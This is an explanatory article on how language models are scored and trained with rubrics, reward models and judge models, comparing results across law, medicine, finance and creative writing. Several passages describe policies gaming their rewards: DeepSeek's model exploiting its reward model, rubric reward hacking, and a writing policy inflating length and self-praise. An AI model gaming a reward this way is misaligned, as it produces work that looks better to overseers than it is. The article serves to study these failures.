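# Must expert-grounded scoring be rebuilt for each professional field?

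## What has to be built before a model can be scored on work with no answer key?

Expert-grounded scoring means grading a language model's output against standards that come from people who know the work, such as lawyers for a lease, physicians for medical advice, or editors for an essay. Developers use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. Mathematics and programming can often do without it, because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. Most professional work has no such check. Two competent solicitors will write different memos about the same lease, and only someone who knows leases will notice if a third, equally fluent memo misses the one clause that matters.

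This kind of scoring takes experts' time, and each field needs different experts. A field is a professional or subject area with its own standards of good work, such as contract law or clinical medicine. A developer can pay for a scoring system once if most of it carries over from law to medicine. If little of it does, every profession needs its own, and those whose experts are scarce or expensive may wait longest for capable models.

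### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model in training, or policy, attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and the training program adjusts the policy so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The researchers tell the policy only how well it did, not how to reach a good answer, as Emma Jordan of the University of Pittsburgh explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

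One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning models it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the policy wrote 16 answers. The program scored them all and gave each one an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The adjustment applies equally to every word of an answer, whether the passage is good or bad. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model keep training stable.

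Because only the comparison within the group counts, the policy can learn from a group of mediocre answers as long as their scores differ, but it learns nothing when the scores are identical. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a pass/fail score gives every answer the same result. If the policy succeeds on one attempt in ten and writes eight attempts, all eight fail about 43% of the time. The most training is therefore wasted on the hardest tasks, and a score that gives partial credit can recover some of that training.

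DeepSeek scored mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking an answer. A rule compared the final answer with the correct one, or a compiler ran the code on test cases. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written solutions to imitate. For general questions and writing, the company had no such rule, so it used reward models, which learn to predict how good a response is from preference data (records of which of two responses someone judged better). It used those scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training led the model being trained to exploit the reward model. Training past the point where a rising score still means better work is called over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* ends by naming writing as a task for which dependable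 rewards are hard to construct.

### The parts of a grounded scoring system

Grounded scoring bases the score on something other than the scoring model's opinion, such as expert criteria, expert preferences, a trusted answer or an observed outcome. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to review commercial leases for tenants.

The developer first needs a set of tasks, each pairing a lease with an instruction a client might give. The tasks must resemble real work and be hard enough that the policy's attempts differ in quality, because GRPO learns from those differences.

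The next step is to state what good work is. Lawyers can do this through preferences, by picking the better of two memos, or by writing a rubric. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually for one task, and a response either meets or fails each criterion. A preference is quicker to give, but it leaves out the reason for the choice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sets four requirements for a rubric's criteria. They must be written in plain words, have a clear structure, divide into independent units, and allow separate evaluators to check them and get the same result.

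Many tasks also need reference material, such as a reference answer, which is a trusted solution that the judge sees and the policy does not. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, builds its method on this asymmetry. The judge reads source material that the policy never sees, so the policy cannot copy it.

The judge itself has to be a machine, for reasons of volume. DeepSeek's first reasoning model went through 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or some 5.3 million answers, and no panel of lawyers could mark that many memos. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares responses, with or without a rubric. Its faults are well known. In Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*|

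The judge's weaknesses include a preference for longer responses, a preference for its own writing, and trouble with questions it could not have answered itself. The last weakness bears directly on specialist work.

Finally, experts have to mark a sample by hand so that the developer can compare their marks with the judge's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways a rubric score can mislead. A weak judge may mark criteria as met when stronger judges would not. The rubric may also leave something out, so that even an accurate judge using it prefers responses that judges without the rubric consider worse overall. Comparing marks on each criterion catches only the first problem. To find what the rubric leaves out, the developer also has to ask the experts which memo they would rather send.

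The system that Bansal and colleagues built at the fund manager Vanguard shows that this preparation can be small. Experts graded roughly 100 pairs of a question and a rewritten search query, and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked the judge's scores against held-back expert grades before training the policy. Scores differed within 44% of groups, against 6.5% with a pass/fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6.7% on one measure. This is weaker evidence about finance than the setting suggests, because the training questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge collection, and part of the reward came from an automatic check for known answers in the retrieved passages.

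### From a lease to a clinic

The usual way to turn a rubric into a number is a weighted share:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose the lease rubric has four criteria. Finding the break clause, which lets the tenant leave early, and stating the right notice period each have a weight of 5. Flagging that the lease lacks a guarantor has a weight of 3, and using plain language has a weight of 1, for a total of 14. A memo that gets everything except the notice period scores 9/14, or 0.64. A memo that flags the missing guarantor in plain language but misses both the break clause and the notice period scores 4/14, or 0.29.

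Suppose the policy writes four memos: a perfect one, the 0.64 memo, and two that score 0.29. The group average is 0.55, and the advantages are about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. GRPO therefore reinforces the 0.64 memo, including its wrong notice period, because it scored above the group average. If the policy improves and the average rises above 0.64, the same memo would get a negative advantage.

The formula refers only to positive weights because some rubrics also subtract points, including the one for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and harmful advice lowers the total. Only the positive points count in the divisor, and a total below zero becomes zero.

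The developer can keep the formula and the whole training loop when moving from leases to clinical advice, because GRPO accepts any number as a reward, whatever its origin. The developer has to change the tasks, the reference material and nearly all the criteria. Of the four lease criteria, only plain language would make sense in a clinic, and it accounts for one point in fourteen.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a clinical rubric that gives an example of what can replace an answer key. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric's positive weights add up to 22, with 5 for the formula,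 5 for the safe dose, and the rest for explaining the caution, showing the calculation and using the patient's data.

A response that applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data and recommends the full 780 earns 5 and 3, loses 1 for ignoring the risk of overcorrection, and scores 7/22, or 0.32. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, a response that lacks an essential item is invalid, but the weighted sum still gives this one nearly a third of the marks. A penalty of −10 for the dangerous dose would have reduced its score to zero. The scoring method allows either penalty, so a clinician has to decide which errors deserve the larger one.

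The same rubric also shows that expertise can sit in either the judge or the criteria. "States the right notice period" is useful only to a judge that can work out the right period from the lease or a reference answer, whereas "Recommends about 150 milliequivalents" includes the fact in the criterion. Gunjal and colleagues make this a design rule, under which a reader without medical training should be able to apply each criterion as written. The more knowledge the criteria contain, the less the judge needs, which makes the judge easier to reuse but the criteria harder to reuse. *Health-SCORE* (2026) places broad standards such as "helpful, honest and harmless" at the opposite end of the range. These suit any field but often miss the errors peculiar to a situation, and the judge has to supply the specialist knowledge they leave out.

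### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested whether rubrics could be used as the reward in training as well as to score finished models. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. For each prompt, an OpenAI model, o3-mini or GPT-4o, used the question and a reference answer to write a synthetic rubric, meaning one written by a model instead of a human expert. The model sorted the criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall", which covers common mistakes. Rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Expert knowledge entered only through the reference answers, which the researchers allowed to come from human experts or stronger models.

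The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In what the paper calls explicit aggregation, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted share. In implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The researchers compared both with simpler rewards on HealthBench-1k, a 1,000-conversation subset of HealthBench. The first version of the paper gave these results, with GPT-4o as the writer of the synthetic rubrics:

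| Reward used in training | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Simple 1–10 rating, no rubric | 0.2489 |
| Fixed generic criteria, the same for every prompt | 0.2472 |
| 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 0.3155 |
| Synthetic rubric, explicit aggregation | 0.2979 |
| Synthetic rubric, implicit aggregation | 0.3194 |

The rise from 0.2489 to 0.3194 is a relative gain of 28%, the figure also given in Scale AI's own summary, *Rubrics as Rewards*. The version that Gunjal and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 replaces that figure with a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over simple ratings, achieved by the best variant. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain fell from 13% in the first version to 7%. The science result was always the less certain of the two, since the best score of 0.386 had a standard deviation of 0.041 over four runs.

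The comparison with the simple rating somewhat overstates the rubric's benefit. A judge given a reference answer but no rubric reached 0.3155, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the whole improvement over the simple rating. On those figures, most of the improvement came from the trusted answer, and rewriting it as a checklist added little. Rubrics helped more in a further experiment, in which the researchers trained on HealthBench's own prompts. There the simple rating led to a score of 23.9% and the rating against a reference answer to 31.7%. Synthetic rubrics led to 32.0% when their writer had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one, while physicians' own rubrics led to 34.8%. So the checklist can add something, and it adds more when its writer has a trusted answer.

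The weights mattered less than the lease example might suggest. The score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with the full rubric. Leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference either. The researchers' explanation is that foreseeing the mistakes that matter may take a human expert's intuition, which the model writing the rubrics lacked.

Two features of the design limit how far the results generalize. HealthBench is a rubric test, so a policy trained to satisfy checklists has an advantage on it that it would not have with a patient. The policy and the judge were also small and far less capable than the models of late 2026. The paper's tests suggest that a stronger judge might need less help from a rubric, since rubrics improved the accuracy of the smallest judges most.

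### Three claims about transfer

The same rubric-scoring method worked in both medicine and science, but the researchers produced new criteria for every prompt, trained a separate policy for each field, and tested each policy in its own field. The experiment therefore leaves open two other questions, whether criteria produced for one field would work in the other and whether a policy trained in one would.

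Judge transfer means that a judge built for one field also works in another. A developer can test this by giving the judge from the lease project a clinical rubric and comparing its marks with physicians' marks. Gunjal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single reward model supervised training in medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics without being adjusted for each field. This is evidence for judge transfer, but it doesn't establish who must write the criteria.

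Criteria transfer means that the standards themselves hold in the new field. The test is whether criteria from other fields rank clinical answers as physicians would. The generic criteria in the table are a partial test because they were the same for every response: it should be correct, complete, concise and useful. Physicians would accept these standards, but using them as a training reward worked no better than using a rating made without criteria.

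Policy transfer is the claim that a model trained in one field improves in another. Bhattarai and colleagues promise something like this with the phrase "generalizable reasoning" in their subtitle. A model can improve in this way even if the scoring criteria don't transfer. For example, a model that has learned from leases to read the whole document and check every figure might give better clinical advice, even though a lease rubric would be useless for scoring that advice.

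The three also differ in what work they would save. With a judge that works in every field, the developer doesn't have to train a new one, but physicians must still supply the criteria or the reference answers on which the criteria are based. Policy transfer could save far more, because the developer might not need to train on clinical tasks. Testing whether the clinical advice improved would still require clinical tasks, clinical standards and physicians to check the marking.

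## Do general preferences predict what specialists prefer?

General preferences partly predict what specialists prefer. Developers already have reward models trained on general preference data, which mostly records choices between chatbot answers and favours helpful, fluent ones. If such a model predicted what lawyers or physicians prefer, a developer entering a new field could avoid collecting specialists' preferences. On one set of Chinese legal tasks, the best of these models pick the better response about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To do better, a developer can use a stronger general model, show the scorer a trusted answer, or collect preferences from specialists. The most helpful option varies by field.

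### How choices become a score

The standard way of turning preference pairs into a score, set out in *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

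Suppose the model scores one lease memo 2.0 and another 0.5. The predicted chance that a rater chooses the first memo depends only on the difference between the scores. Here the difference is 1.5, so the chance is 0.82, and it would be the same for scores of 12.0 and 10.5. If the rater chooses the first memo, the training program makes a small correction, proportional to 0.18. If the rater chooses the second, the correction is proportional to 0.82 and moves the scores the opposite way.

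The formula does not include the reasons for raters' choices. Suppose raters who have never handled a lease compare a short memo that finds the break clause with a long one that misses it, and seven in ten choose the long one. The best-fitting scores put the long memo ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. After training on thousands of similar pairs, the model gives long memos higher scores but has learned nothing about break clauses. Any legal knowledge in its scores must come from the language model the developers built it on.

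A policy can exploit the raters' tastes. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained one policy on creative writing with a reward model that outputs a single number, and another with a reward model that compares two texts in words. The first policy's responses were 45% longer on average than the second's, and its passages explaining or praising its own work were seven times as long.

A scalar reward model outputs one number. Developers train a generative reward model to write out a comparison before picking the better response. They can also skip this training and ask a general-purpose model which response is better.

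### A test on Chinese law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared all three kinds of scorer on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. The tasks fall into five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting a timeline from a case), analysis (identifying the disputed issues), decision (predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment).

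About 30 models generated the responses. Legal annotators used reference answers to write rubrics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most responses against these rubrics. A few tasks used a rule instead, such as deducting a point for each month a predicted sentence was off. The researchers paired responses with clearly different scores, and five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking the pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if the student's choice matched the automatic score.

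| Scorer | Kind | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General model | 86.85% |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 83.66% |
| Qwen3-235B | General model | 81.52% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Generative reward model | 78.25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 75.69% |
| LegalOne-8B | Legal model, asked to judge | 74.68% |

Small gaps near the top mean little, because the human annotators agreed with each other only about 80% of the time in a blind check of 5% of the pairs. The pairs are also easier than real disputes between lawyers, because the researchers discarded close calls and any pair on which the student and the automatic score disagreed.

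LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, ranked below the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. It scored higher on knowledge (83.50% against 76.47%) but lower on writing (54.84%, close to chance, against 70.56%). *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well 32 models chose between answers about medical images, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, built for medicine, also did little better than chance. Those models are now old, but the result in law is recent. Training a model to answer specialist questions doesn't reliably teach it to judge other answers.

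### Is it the training or the size?

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the most dependable legal scorers and that preferences from general data "hardly transfer to the legal domain". Their ranking supports the first claim but is poor evidence for the second, because the general models at the top are far larger than the reward models below them. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rises sharply with size, from 55.41% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.69% at 8 billion and 81.52% at 235 billion.

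A fairer test compares each reward model with an untrained relative of the same size. Their published scores allow seven such comparisons:

| Starting model | Asked to judge, untrained | Reward model built on it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.69% | Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, 78.25% | +2.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.69% | Skywork-V2, 78.14% | +2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.78% | RM-R1, 68.22% | +2.44 |
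| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.36% | Skywork-V2, 70.85% | +3.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.36% | RM-RB2, 68.90% | +1.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.36% | Older Skywork model, 67.02% | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.20% | Skywork-V2, 71.37% | +15.17 |

Six of the seven reward models beat their relatives. Most of the gains are small, and with 1,331 pairs each score has a standard error of more than a point. Skywork-V2's lead over Qwen3-8B also shrinks to about 1.5 points when Qwen3-8B answers without first reasoning at length. Even so, the results point to modest positive transfer. General preference training gave an 8-billion-parameter model about the same accuracy on Chinese law as Qwen3-14B, which scored 77.84% without that training, but it couldn't make up for a much larger difference in size.

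### Three ways to improve a legal scorer

The same experiments show what a developer could do with a mediocre scorer such as Qwen3-8B:

| Change | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 75.69% |
| Train it on 39,000 legal pairs as a scalar reward model | 72.95% |
| Train it on the same pairs as a generative reward model | 78.96% |
| Replace it with Qwen3-235B | 81.52% |
| Show it a reference answer | 82.26% |
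| Replace it with Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85% |
| Replace it with Claude Opus 4.7 and show that a reference answer | 91.81% |

Huang and colleagues tested reference answers on five judges, and all five became more accurate, by 3 to 8 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 80.54% to 88.73%, and Qwen3-14B rose to 86.14%, almost matching Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy without a reference. The benefit was greatest on tasks with a definite answer, such as decision tasks, where GPT-5.2 rose from 78.89% to 93.92%. On writing tasks, GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 became less accurate when given a reference answer, perhaps because a good indictment can differ greatly from the reference.

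The design favours reference answers, though. Every query had one, the researchers gave priority to tasks with clear criteria, and the annotators used the references to write the rubrics that decided which response was better. A judge given the reference therefore has much of the information that determined the correct choice. The gain from references would probably be smaller in a field where trusted answers don't exist or conflict.

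The small gain from legal pairs also needs qualifying, because no lawyer chose between the responses. GPT-5.2 scored six responses to each question against a reference answer, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. About 33,000 of the 39,000 pairs came from examination questions. The experiment shows that machine-labelled pairs on legal subjects add little to a capable model, but it did not test what the considered choices of practising lawyers would add.

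Even these pairs helped a weaker model. On Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 65.78%, a scalar reward model trained on only 6,000 legal pairs reached 73.03%, more than the 71.11% the same model reached with a reference answer. General pairs worked better for Qwen3-8B. Skywork-V2, which was trained on them, scored 78.14%, while the scalar model trained on legal pairs scored 72.95%. This shows that a legal subject is not enough to make preference data valuable, but it doesn't prove general preferences superior, because the two training sets differed in much besides their subject.

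Asking each judge to write its own rubric before comparing the responses made little difference for four of the five, but it lowered Kimi K2.5's score from 80.65% to 71.83%. The researchers suggest that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that missed the legal point.

Huang and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the pairs mattered in use. They had Qwen3-4B write four responses to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, then had ten scorers each pick the best response. The scorers ranked in almost exactly the same order as they had on the pairs, so more accurate scorers generally selected better legal work. Choosing with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average result from 51.02 to 54.29, and choosing with Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B raised it to 52.38. However, picking from four finished answers puts much less pressure on a scorer than thousands of training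 steps would.

### What specialist pairs can teach

How researchers build the pairs can matter more than which field they come from. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower skill on a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench. The scorer receives a question and ten retrieved passages, and must favour answers that the passages support. If the passages don't contain the answer, it should favour a response that admits this. The 1,220 pairs were derived from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and language models wrote and labelled the responses.

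The researchers trained Ministral-8B, a small open model, on several sets of pairs and tested it on 156 legal ones:

| Training pairs | Legal pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Legal, with lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| General, plus legal with lengths balanced | 84.9% |

General pairs helped more than legal ones, but only by about nine test pairs. Rewriting refusals and bad answers to resemble good answers in length and structure helped much more. In the original legal pairs, correct refusals were often shorter than unsupported answers, and complete answers were often longer than incomplete ones, so length interfered with training.

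Franzone and colleagues then tested the trained model on American law. It gained 16.2 points on yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes but only 4.3 on bar examination questions, and two newer Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either. Part of the housing gain came from correcting the untrained model's tendency to answer "yes" to almost everything. Checking an answer against a passage seems to carry over between legal systems more easily than legal reasoning does. Lawyers haven't checked the pairs, so the results are weak evidence of what lawyers prefer.

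The case for specialist data is much stronger in medicine. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built 50,000 training examples with a detailed rubric for each question. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics, medical professionals corrected them in batches, and GPT-4.1 marked the responses. On a separate set of 795 cases marked by licensed physicians, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on these examples picked the better response 86.55% of the time. Qwen3-8B without this training scored 64.30%, and GPT-5 scored 76.42%. PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a reward model trained on general preferences, scored 58.95%. Meditron-70B, a medical model almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B, scored 53.40%.

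The specialist reward model's advantage came from safety. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate on ordinary clinical quality, at 92.06% against 90.26%, but it trailed by ten points on safety, where it had to spot what these physicians treated as an unacceptable risk. Safety decides the overall result because Geng and colleagues rank a response with fewer safety violations higher whatever its other merits. The researchers built the training and test sets with the same procedure, which gives their own model an advantage that it might lose with another hospital's standards. The test also contains only 230 safety comparisons.

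### Creative writing

In law and medicine, a strong general model can use facts to tell a good response from a bad one. Facts help much less with fiction. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere assembled 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They screened out responses with factual and grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length, so the remaining pairs differed mostly in originality, style or emotional effect. Trained annotators chose the text they preferred in each pair, and at least two of three had to agree.

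Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing, although models of this kind reach 95% on a general benchmark. Fourteen general models averaged 53.9%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones, but they did much worse here than on other tasks. Results also varied by genre, with one scorer getting 61.5% on Chinese role-playing texts and 18.2% on Chinese poetry.

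A generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did far better, scoring 81.8% on the English pairs. The researchers credit its reasoning before it gives a verdict. That can't fully explain the result, because two other reward models that reason in the same way scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and general models that reason at length had no advantage. The success also didn't carry over to law, where a model of the same name and size scored 68.22% on the pairs of Huang and colleagues, about ten points behind the best reward models on that test.

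Preferences collected for writing help more consistently. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit users' preferences between stories. These models beat general models without such training, and the right preference data mattered more than the number of parameters. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a generative reward model trained for writing, about 78% for leading scalar models and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when people compared newly generated stories for *LitBench*, they disagreed with the reward model about 40% of the time. Expert data didn't remove this disagreement. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a reward model trained on professional writers' edits matched experts' choices 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its two scores were more than a point apart.

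More capable models haven't closed the gap by themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sections for academic papers, one from the published paper, written by humans, and the other written by a model. Both judges tended to favour the model's version. Fitting the rubrics to a set of good human-written sections made the human versions score higher, including on new papers. The test assumes that the published section is the better one, which won't always be true. If it usually is, a developer who trains a policy with an unadjusted judge will reward prose that experts dislike.

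### What specialists' own choices leave out

Specialist preferences have some of the same faults as general ones. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,530 choices from 51 American lawyers on 30 tasks typical of large law firms. The lawyers chose between documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. This figure somewhat understates their agreement, because they generally saw different documents of the same intended quality.

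The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. The researchers had lawyers judge another 300 pairs in which the better document was shorter, and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing. Thorough legal work is often longer for good reason, so favoring length is not pure bias, but a reward model trained on such choices could easily learn to favor longer documents regardless of quality.

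Pairwise choices still had practical advantages over the rubrics that came with the tasks. Lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a choice and 4.7 minutes to score one document. The rubric scores put the better document ahead only 54.2% of the time. A stronger judge model also did not always agree more closely with the lawyers. GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels had an average correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' ranking, compared with 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Both figures are rough because each task had only three levels to rank.

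In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians also rated the responses for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians rated the answer they chose as no safer than the one they rejected 46% of the time. Usually they rated the two equally safe, and they chose the more dangerous answer in only 4% of cases. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call these surface features, but completeness also affects quality, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is a worse answer. Still, a reward model trained only on the choices has no information about whether clinicians were responding to safety or to presentation.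 Asking for a separate safety rating, as this study did, would help distinguish the two.

### Which improvement to pay for

In fields with settled answers, adding a reference answer is the most worthwhile improvement. On the legal pairs, switching from Qwen3-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11 points, compared with 7 for a reference answer, but a developer already using the strongest available model has no better one to switch to. A reference answer still added 5 points to Claude Opus 4.7 and required no training.

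How the developer uses a reference answer matters. Treating it as the chosen response in a pair, with a model's attempt as the rejected one, can teach the model to copy the reference's length without making it more accurate. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found this in models that interpret medical images, where the references were short and structured and the models' answers were long and explanatory. Showing the reference to a judge avoids this particular problem.

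Finance shows that the advantage can disappear when professionals disagree. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Song and Bai (2026) graded different analysts' financial models of the same company against one another. The median score was 0.33, so a judge using one analyst's model as the reference would have failed much of the other analysts' work. Song and Bai use rules to check the parts of a financial model that have right answers, such as whether the balance sheet balances. Assumptions about the company's future need a different kind of evidence.

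Specialist preferences are most useful there, and on matters such as a story's style or the level of risk that a physician will accept. They can't settle every comparison. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), senior financial experts agreed with each other on 71% of randomly chosen pairs of answers, and an automatic scoring method matched their verdicts on 73.3%. Once a scorer agrees with experts about as often as they agree among themselves, collecting more expert choices of the same kind is unlikely to improve it much.

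Adapting a general judge to a new field may take only a modest amount of data. *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes using 200 to 500 examples labelled by people, from which a panel of models generates written deliberations for further training. The evidence from law and medicine suggests that a few hundred pairs labelled by experts would be a better starting point than tens of thousands labelled by a model. The answers in each pair would be similar in length, and dangerous errors would be marked separately.

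## Can one judge model apply criteria in every field?

One judge model can serve several fields when each criterion states exactly what a good response contains. A judge trained to grade science answers is only slightly less accurate on medical ones. Judges are less reliable when a criterion relies on knowledge or conventions that only people in the field share. On one test of research taste, the best model agreed with experts only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

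Here the developer supplies the rubric, and the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. In the legal tests, by contrast, a scorer had to work out on its own which response was better.

### Three ways to read a verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict is to have the judge read the question, the response and one criterion, such as "States that the tenant must give six months' notice", and write "yes" or "no". But small models sometimes write something that the scoring program can't use, and a bare "yes" doesn't show how close the decision was.

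A developer can avoid both problems by using the model's probabilities. Before writing anything, a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is. The program takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and computes:

score = sigmoid(log P(yes) − log P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and other words share the rest, the score is 0.75.

A probe uses the model's internal state instead of its written output. At each layer, the model represents the text as a list of numbers. The probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the response meets the criterion. The developer trains these weights on criteria already marked as met or unmet and leaves the language model unchanged.

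Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the three methods on 300 science questions, using rubrics from the scientific set that Gunjal and colleagues built. They counted GPT-4o's verdicts as the right answers. The scores are macro-F1, on which 1 means perfect agreement:

| Judge | Written answer | Yes/no probabilities | Probe |
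|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

A probe on the smallest model did better than the written answers of a model 13 times as large. The small models' internal states evidently held information that was missing from their answers. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it learned from 1,000 marked questions and the other two methods learned from none. When the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model itself to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, its written answers improved to 0.708, still well short of the probe's 0.835.

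### What macro-F1 measures

Simple accuracy can overstate how well a judge model applies criteria. If a set of responses meets 80 of 100 criteria, a judge that always answers "met" is 80% accurate but misses all 20 failures.

Macro-F1 exposes this judge by scoring the two verdicts separately. For each verdict, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

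F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The careless judge gets 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44. A better judge might recognise 70 of the 80 met criteria and 12 of the 20 unmet ones. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 82%, but its macro-F1 is 0.73. It still misses eight of the 20 unmet criteria, so a score in the low 0.70s can look better than it is.

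### From science to medicine and back

To test judge transfer, Xie and colleagues trained one probe on science rubrics and another on medical rubrics, both on Qwen3-1.7B, and tested each in both fields without further adjustment. They also measured how closely the scores for whole responses followed GPT-4o's:

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 on criteria | Correlation of whole-response scores |
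|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Science | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.720 |
| Medicine | Science | 0.702 | 0.580 |

Using a probe from the other field lowered macro-F1 by 0.064 in medicine and 0.052 in science. But on whole medical responses, the science probe's scores followed GPT-4o's more closely than the medical probe's did. This may be because macro-F1 depends on the probe's threshold between "met" and "not met", whereas the whole-response score uses the probabilities directly. A probe whose threshold is wrong for a new field can still score better responses above worse ones. Since GRPO trains on whole-response scores, using a probe from another field might harm training less than the drop in macro-F1 suggests. The researchers didn't test this, because they trained policies only on science.

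The test conditions favoured transfer. Both sets of rubrics came from Gunjal and colleagues and had the same format. Both also put the specialist knowledge into the criteria, so the judge had to do little more than read carefully.

The labels are a larger limitation. In both fields they came from GPT-4o rather than from scientists or clinicians, so a probe could do well in a new field by reproducing how GPT-4o grades. Members of the research team checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 responses to general prompts and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. The check is weak evidence about medical rubrics, on which GPT-4o may differ from physicians in ways that the probe would copy.

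### How much adjustment a judge needs

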